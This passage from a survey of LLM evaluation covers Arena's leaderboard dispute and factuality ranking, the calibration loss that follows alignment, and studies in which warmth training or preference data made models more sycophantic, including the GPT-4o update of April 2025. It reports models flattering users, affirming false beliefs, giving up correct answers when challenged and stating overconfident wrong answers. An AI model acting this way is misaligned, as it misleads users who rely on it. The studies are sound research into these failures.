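Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of their models appeared in unusually few battles. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the paper's main charges.

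| Charge | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta privately tested 27 variants in one month before Llama 4, and providers could publish only their best score | Any provider may test variants if there is capacity; the policy has been public since March 2024 |
| Choosing the best of many variants inflates scores | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes arrive |
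| Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9% | Open models made up 40.9%, counting those whose developers release only the weights |
| Training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate | The experiment used Arena-Hard, which has an AI judge and no human votes |
| Arena had quietly retired 205 models but listed only 47 as retired | It will mark retired models clearly |

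The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, and put the open-weight share at 29.7%. Adding the fully open-source models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena's estimate of the effect of luck is plausible. In July 2026, a Meta model with 3,750 votes had a margin of error of 10 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site. That implies a standard error of about 5 points. If 27 equally good variants each had that standard error, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average.

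But private testing can also raise a score without luck, because if voters like some variants more than others, choosing the most popular one gives a lasting advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. However, these are the models best at winning votes, and a developer could unknowingly choose one that flatters voters or overstates its confidence.

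When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that, even without human votes, a model can learn a great deal about what this kind of comparison rewards.

The researchers also called for a ban on withdrawing scores, a published limit on private variants, equal rules for retiring models, and fairer selection of models for battles. In September 2025, Arena began to label an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public release.

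### Checking the claims themselves

By 2026, Arena's regression corrected for several influences besides style. In May, for example, it added a term for an advantage that some votes gave to the answer on the left. But a regression can correct only for what Arena measures, and it had no measure of truth. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality ranking for its text and search leaderboards. Arena describes the procedure as follows:

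1. It takes a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A statement of the US president's age qualifies, but an opinion on the president's performance doesn't.
3. Search agents look for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena then adjusts these probabilities using a set of verified examples.
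4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, and a wider gap makes a stronger win.

Arena labelled over 2 million claims in this way, including more than 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles and over 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of text battles and 88% of search battles. Text answers averaged five claims, of which 87% were true. Search answers averaged nearly ten, of which 89% were true. On average, a text answer contained about 0.65 claims that the checker labelled false.

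The factuality result for a battle is a number between 0 and 1:

$$y=\sigma\Big(\frac{\bar p_A-\bar p_B}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the two answers' average probabilities, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the gap between them counts. Arena chose $\tau$ so that factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Since most votes are all-or-nothing, $\tau$ must be low enough to push many results towards 0 or 1, so a modest gap can count as a clear win.

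Suppose the checker is certain about every claim in the two answers about the Suez Canal. The short answer then averages 1.0 and the polished one 0.75. If $\tau$ is 0.1, an illustrative value, the short answer's factuality result is 0.92.

If neither answer in a battle contains a checkable claim, Arena leaves the battle out of the factuality calculation. If only one answer contains checkable claims, the battle is a tie when those claims are mostly true. That answer loses when they are mostly false. A model that never made a factual claim could therefore never lose on factuality. Arena relies on human votes to penalize such evasiveness.

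The measure also gives every claim equal weight. If the polished answer had added sixteen true details about the canal, its average would have risen to 0.95, although it would still have given the wrong opening date.

### Combining votes with factuality

Arena finds one set of model ratings that fits both kinds of result. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta)=(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}}(\beta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}(\beta)$$

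plus a small term that keeps the ratings stable. Each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the ratings $\beta$ fit one set of results, and the factuality weight $w$ is 0.25 by default.

With only two models, the combined win rate is three quarters of the vote share plus one quarter of the average factuality result. A model that wins 60% of the votes stays ahead unless its average factuality result falls below 20%. A model that wins 53% falls behind if its result is below 41%. The factuality weight matters most among models with similar vote shares, which include most of the leaders.

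Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes a 25% weight for factuality as a balance that keeps unfactual models from scoring high while respecting human preferences. Arena didn't derive the figure from the harm that errors cause or from what users say they would give up for accuracy. The same page argues against a 100% weight because people would usually prefer an informative answer that is 90% true to an entirely true one that says very little. That is a good reason to count both factuality and human preference, but it supports a weight of 10% or 50% equally well. Someone asking about a drug dose might want a higher weight than someone planning a party. Users can't change the weight on the leaderboard, though Arena has published charts showing how scores vary with the weight.

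### Which models moved

As the weight on factuality increased, scores rose or stayed the same for OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models, and fell or stayed the same for Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models. Scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 dropped sharply. Most open models' scores also fell, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and Tencent's Hy3 preview were exceptions. IT之家 reported that in the week before the launch, Claude models had held the first five places in the ordinary text ranking and Muse Spark 1.1 the sixth.

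Nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters over time, but Arena found that only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still Gemini 2.5, despite several newer releases. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4, though later versions recovered. These comparisons can't show that training for human preference caused the declines, because developers change many things between versions.

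Arena does not report how often voters preferred the less accurate answer. It reports only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. The share of individual votes that went to the less accurate answer can't be calculated from a correlation between models, but Arena could calculate it from the battles it audited, since it has both a vote and a factuality result for each.

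### How far to trust the checker

The launch post doesn't report how often the checker agrees with human fact-checkers or name the models behind the search agents. The adjustment in step 3 is meant to ensure that about 80% of claims rated at 80% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. A checker can meet that standard and still be poor at telling true claims from false ones. In an extreme case, it could rate every claim at 87%, the overall share of true claims, and identify no errors.

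Arena describes its checker as "very pedantic", so some of the claims it rejects may contain only trivial mistakes. Checker errors that affect all models equally would mostly cancel out in the ranking, but others could favour particular models. For example, if the agents fail to find evidence for obscure but true claims, models that give detailed specialist answers will rank too low. AI judges' preference for their own answers could also bias the ranking, although checking claims against web sources should limit this.

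### An optional setting

Users see the factuality ranking only if they select it in the leaderboard's filters. In late October 2026, the *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a benchmark-tracking site, still listed the style-controlled ranking as the default view. Developers therefore have more to gain from winning votes than from avoiding false claims, unless their customers look beyond the default.

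News coverage can reinforce this. In November, IT之家 led its weekly summary with the ordinary ranking, where Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. The site warned readers that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences rather than absolute ability. However, a model can rank high without being less accurate. Gemini 4 Carbon also has the 4.2% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

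## Base and aligned models compared: confident wrong answers

Most accuracy scores count a wrong answer the same whether the model gave it a high or low probability. To catch errors, software built on a language model can often read the probabilities the model gave to its words, accept the answers with high probabilities and send the rest to a person. This works only if the model gives lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

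A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested calibration on questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

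The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives another 100 at 50% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

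As with Arena's claim checker, a low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their aligned versions. The questions came from PopQA and from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. For confidence, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $T$ tokens in an answer:

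$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

They then divided the answers into four groups by whether each answer was right and whether $\bar p$ was at least 95%. The table shows how the groups changed between the base and aligned versions of Qwen3 8B.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 1,885 → 5,140 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Below 95% | 8,318 → 3,308 | 11,986 → 11,993 |

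The number of confident errors, the group at the top right, rose 35-fold. In one of them, Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with 98.7% confidence. Confident errors also rose in the other four pairs, by 10-fold to 20-fold.

| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% |
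| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% |

The 35-fold figure is so large partly because the base models rarely reached 95% confidence. Their aligned versions did so much more often, for right answers as well as wrong ones. The third column allows for this difference, and its figures rose three-fold to ten-fold. If a company accepted every answer above 95% and had a person check the rest, about one in 40 of the accepted answers from the base Qwen3 8B would be wrong. With the aligned version, it would be one in four. But the base model would create far more unnecessary checking, because the person would have to review more than 8,000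 of its right answers.

Huang and colleagues found that a stricter confidence threshold helped only a little. Discarding the least certain fifth of the aligned Qwen3 8B's confident answers raised the share of correct answers from 73.8% to 79.3%. Asking again was not much better, as 68% of the errors persisted when they sampled ten new answers to questions that the aligned Mistral 7B had confidently got wrong.

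Telling Qwen3 8B to reply "I do not know" when unsure removed 75% of the confident wrong answers in a balanced sample, but also 35% of the confident right ones. Because the model normally gives about three confident right answers for every confident wrong one, the instruction would remove more right answers than wrong ones overall.

### How much comes from the chat format?

The base models received an instruction and two solved examples before each question. The aligned models received the instruction and the question in their usual chat format, without examples. To measure the effect of the format, the researchers also gave three aligned models the questions as plain text. The table shows the number of confident errors.

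| Model | Base | Aligned, chat format | Aligned, plain text | Share of the rise that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the increase. Their counts don't support this for Llama or Qwen, where most of the increase disappeared without the chat format. The aligned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. However, the plain-text prompt also left out the instruction and the two examples, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weights.

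### Changes at each stage of training

Because the open Tülu 3 project published a checkpoint after every stage, the researchers could follow one model throughout training. Its answers averaged about three tokens at each stage, so changes in length explain little of the trend.

| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
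|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 6.5% | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 258 | 8% |
| then DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% |
| then reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors more than doubled during DPO. In the Tülu 3 team's own tests, this model's PopQA score didn't change at that stage, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the increase.

In a second series, built on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is misleading because the SFT model answered in whole sentences. These included filler words that it could easily have phrased differently, which lowered the average probability. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

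### Problems with the numbers

A real drop of 8 to 11 points in accuracy would be much larger than most studies of alignment training have found. Some of the drop may come from the form of the answers, as in InstructGPT's reading tests, because the aligned models had no solved examples to copy and a program had to extract a name from each reply. The program would also count an abstention as wrong.

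The same paper's breakdown by benchmark shows the opposite result, with every aligned model beating its base model by 9 to 15 points. The counts of confident errors also differ. In the breakdown, they rise from 92 to 924 for Qwen3 8B (10-fold instead of 35-fold) and from 23 to 672 for Llama 3.1 8B (29-fold instead of 16-fold). The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of results. Both show a large increase in confident errors for every model, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

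The confident errors seem to be real, since two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 493 were false. They did not check the less confident errors, which are far more numerous and could include many matching mistakes.

The measure of confidence is also limited because it is an average per token, so a three-token name that scores 95% may have a total probability of only 86%. Readers don't see these probabilities, and "Saskatoon" looks the same to them whether the model gave it 40% or 98.7%. The results therefore matter most for software that uses the probabilities, and they don't show that aligned models sound more certain in their wording.

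### Other evidence that alignment harms calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already described the effect. The base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and later training made its calibration significantly worse. The base and aligned versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in a range of exams. Accuracy scores alone would therefore not have shown that the base model's probabilities were a better guide to how far to trust each answer.

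In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. This avoids the problem of measuring confidence by wording. In more than 650 tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many aligned models were overconfident. In a series built on Mistral 7B, the DPO version was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better. This supports Huang and colleagues' findings on DPO but suggests that SFT harms calibration less than they found.

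Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each training stage rewards. Pretraining and SFT penalize a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. In a two-way choice, a model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time has an average penalty of $-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673, so training pushes the model towards confidence that matches its accuracy. DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning have no such penalty.

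Step-by-step written reasoning worsened calibration even in base models. On mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples reached a different one, so the models were underconfident.

### Limiting how far DPO can push

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer grows, however wide the margin already is. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model doesn't know the relevant fact, this pressure simply makes it more certain of whatever it says. They changed the loss so that the margin counts only up to a ceiling $M(x)$:

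$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\min\big(\beta g_\theta(y_w)-\beta g_\theta(y_l),\;M(x)\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad M(x)=M_0\,e^{-\gamma H(x)/\ln|V|}$$

$H(x)$ is the entropy of the starting model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. It is zero when the model is certain and reaches $\ln|V|$ when all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With $M_0$ at 3.8 and $\gamma$ at 1, the ceiling falls from 3.8 to 1.4 as the starting model's uncertainty increases. A pair that has reached its ceiling no longer affects training.

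The researchers tested this on the aligned Mistral 7B with 3,000 preference pairs. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, modified DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The 35.3% reduction mostly reflects damage avoided during unusually long training. After eight passes, the modified model made only 3.5% fewer confident errors than the model it started from. A developer who stopped after one pass would gain very little. The modified method protected accuracy, which stayed at 47.6% after eight passes, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 43.8%. But ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.332 after eight.

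### Repairing calibration after alignment

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores for the possible answers by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top answer but doesn't change which answer is on top, so accuracy stays the same.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned four aligned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They attribute overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than raters did and then does the same with multiple-choice options. Their method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard hardly changed. For Tülu 3 8B, ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.024, while temperature scaling lowered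 it to 0.113.

The advantage was less consistent on a science exam that the training data didn't cover, where temperature scaling did as well or better for two of the four models. The tests also included only multiple-choice questions, and the format seems to matter. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B was left out because it showed "decent calibration" in these tests, but Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.262 for its assistant version when it wrote out its answers.

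*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a way to adjust an aligned model's confidence without changing its parameters. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

### Training models to state their confidence

A reader can use a model's confidence only if the model states it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to give a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward was

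$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and it then equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and state its true probability. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property, because a model could score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence than by giving one with an even chance of being right.

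The researchers trained one copy with this reward and another with the ordinary reward for correctness alone. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
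| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, so good token probabilities evidently don't ensure that a model can express its confidence accurately in words. The model trained with the ordinary reward was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed complete certainty in every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The other trained model was almost as accurate, but when one of its right answers was paired with one of its wrong ones, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

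*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by having the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. Unfamiliar questions remain difficult for the original method, and on the six other tests, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy still averaged 21 percentage points.

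## Training for warmth and agreement: when tone costs accuracy

In most of the experiments so far, style changed as a by-product of training for something else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed style on purpose, training five assistants to sound warmer and then testing their accuracy. All five gave more wrong answers. The researchers also tested for sycophancy, which they define as affirming what a user believes whether or not it is correct.

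### How the researchers made the models warmer

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection called ShareGPT. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer tone. Under the instructions printed in the preprint, it had to preserve all factual details while adding empathy, reassurance and an informal style. It also had to validate the user's feelings, so the new replies modelled some acceptance as well as friendliness.

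The researchers then used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on these replies. They compared each original model with the version trained for two passes through the data. Human raters confirmed that the trained versions seemed warmer.

The tests included 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. The MedQA questions come from medical exams, and the researchers reworded them as messages about a relative. Another 125 prompts tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

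### More errors, especially for sad or mistaken users

After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's project page of the same title (2026), a warm model called coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack" instead of dismissing the myth that it helps.

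The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. In other versions, the user stated a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, after adjusting for model and task.

| Version of the question | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
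|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
| User describes the stakes | 7.4 |
| User expresses any emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, but most of the average increases are smaller. The higher figures apply only to some models and versions of the questions.

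Sycophancy explains only part of the lost accuracy. The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on unchanged questions was 6.8 points. Adding a false belief to the questions widened that gap by about four points.

### Ruling out other explanations

The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and short answers tended to be wrong more often. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

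To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would do the same harm, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. This is a good control, but warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and the cold version of GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate.

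Standard tests mostly did not detect the problem. The five warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a school mathematics test, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests as often as before. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, found a modest drop in MMLU scores after similar training in every model it tested.

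Detecting the problem requires free-text answers and several versions of each question: one plain, one that expresses an emotion and one that states a false belief. Comparing the versions also separates sycophancy from ignorance, since a question the model gets wrong in every version adds nothing to the difference in errors between them.

### A challenge from October 2026

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the harm comes mainly from the conversations themselves, because ShareGPT consists of long chats while the tests use single questions. Shi and colleagues built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one copy of each model on warm replies and another on ChatGPT's original replies. The table shows changes from the original models, in points.

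| Model | TruthfulQA, unaltered replies | TruthfulQA, warm | TriviaQA, unaltered replies | TriviaQA, warm | MedQA, unaltered replies | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with unaltered replies and 5.9 with warm ones. Fine-tuning small models on ShareGPT can therefore do as much harm as Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth.

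This does not explain why cold training on the same kind of conversations did so little harm in the earlier study. Model size may matter, because the cold control covered only Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. The unaltered replies may also have been worse examples to imitate than replies rewritten by GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which may miss errors that appear when a model writes freely.

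One of their own experiments suggests that warmth can reduce accuracy even without fine-tuning. Instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%, though some of this drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm instructions increased errors, but less than training did and less consistently.

### How preference data can teach agreement

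The warm models learned from example replies rather than preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that preference data can also teach sycophancy. The paper first showed that five commercial and open assistants were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

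To look for a cause, they analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset covered earlier. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the human rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the rater preferred. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

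The researchers then used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that had helped train Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's error, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the one that a similar reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

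Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a preference for agreement in the reward affects the trained assistant. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with it. As explained earlier, the ideal assistant multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If $m_a$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_c$ is the average over correcting ones, the share of agreeing answers after training, $q$, satisfies

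$$q-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_a-m_c)}{p\,m_a+(1-p)\,m_c}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_a$ exceeds $m_c$. For example, suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. The share of agreeing answers doubles to 40% with $\beta$ at 1, and reaches 65% with $\beta$ at 0.5. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the share rises to just 3% with $\beta$ at 1. A model that rarely agrees with a falsehood before training is therefore much less at risk. The gap in rewards can come from raters who favour agreement, and some reward models score flattery higher than people do.

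### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when none of the preference pairs shows sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 MMLU questions that they could answer correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

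Only 4% of the DPO data consisted of multi-turn conversations. A search found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a right answer in any of them. The researchers traced most of the increase to the pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The larger Qwen model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels cut it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the pairings can't fully separate the two traits.

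These pairs may also have raised Olmo 3's PopQA score during DPO. That stage thus made the model better at recalling facts but more likely to abandon them when a user objected, and a test of single questions would show only the improvement.

DPO does not always have this effect. It slightly lowered the sycophancy rate of Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs came from a wider mix of models. Yao and colleagues likewise found that Tülu 3 gave up correct answers most readily after SFT, while Olmo 2 got worse at every stage. They also found that a claim in the prompt already influences base models, and does so more when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Aligned models followed a wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of questions they could answer when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user sent the same sentence as a reply to the model's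 answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

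The update passed most of OpenAI's checks:

- Offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy.
- None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI trusted the numbers over its testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval was a poor safeguard because people often like sycophancy. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported on a study in *Science* in which participants preferred sycophantic models even when they gave bad advice.

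OpenAI changed the system prompt (ChatGPT's standing instructions) on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous model the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat issues such as hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. Its account includes no measurements of factual accuracy, so the episode shows how a feedback signal can change a model's behaviour but not how many more false answers resulted.

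OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company changed its training for GPT-5, its next major model, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and to produce these results. If it did, the results could overstate the improvement.

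### Warmth without the errors

Models can be trained to sound warm with little loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the same sources as their tests, and again had GPT-4o write warm replies. After training on this set, Llama and DeepSeek kept the same TruthfulQA and TriviaQA scores, while Qwen's fell by two to three points. Adding emotional sentences to the questions lowered TriviaQA scores by four points for the original Llama and DeepSeek, five for the warm Llama, and one for the warm DeepSeek.

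However, training on similar questions may have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth, and this experiment had no neutral-tone version for comparison. The warm models also did worse on a test of whether they stick to their beliefs under pressure. Their honesty scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen, though the test has only 125 items.

Matching tone to the task may work better than being warm everywhere. When Shi and colleagues trained models to be firm with mistaken users and warm only with those seeking emotional support, Qwen's honesty score rose by 20 points, but Llama's fell by 8 and DeepSeek's by 6. GPT-4o mini scored highest on TriviaQA when instructed to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

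In August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer by adding touches such as "Good question". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI described the changes as subtle, and the statement gives no figures for sycophancy or factual accuracy. A sycophancy test alone could miss much of the harm, since most of the extra errors Ibrahim and colleagues found did not depend on the user stating a false belief.

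## FLAME and later methods that train on factual preference pairs

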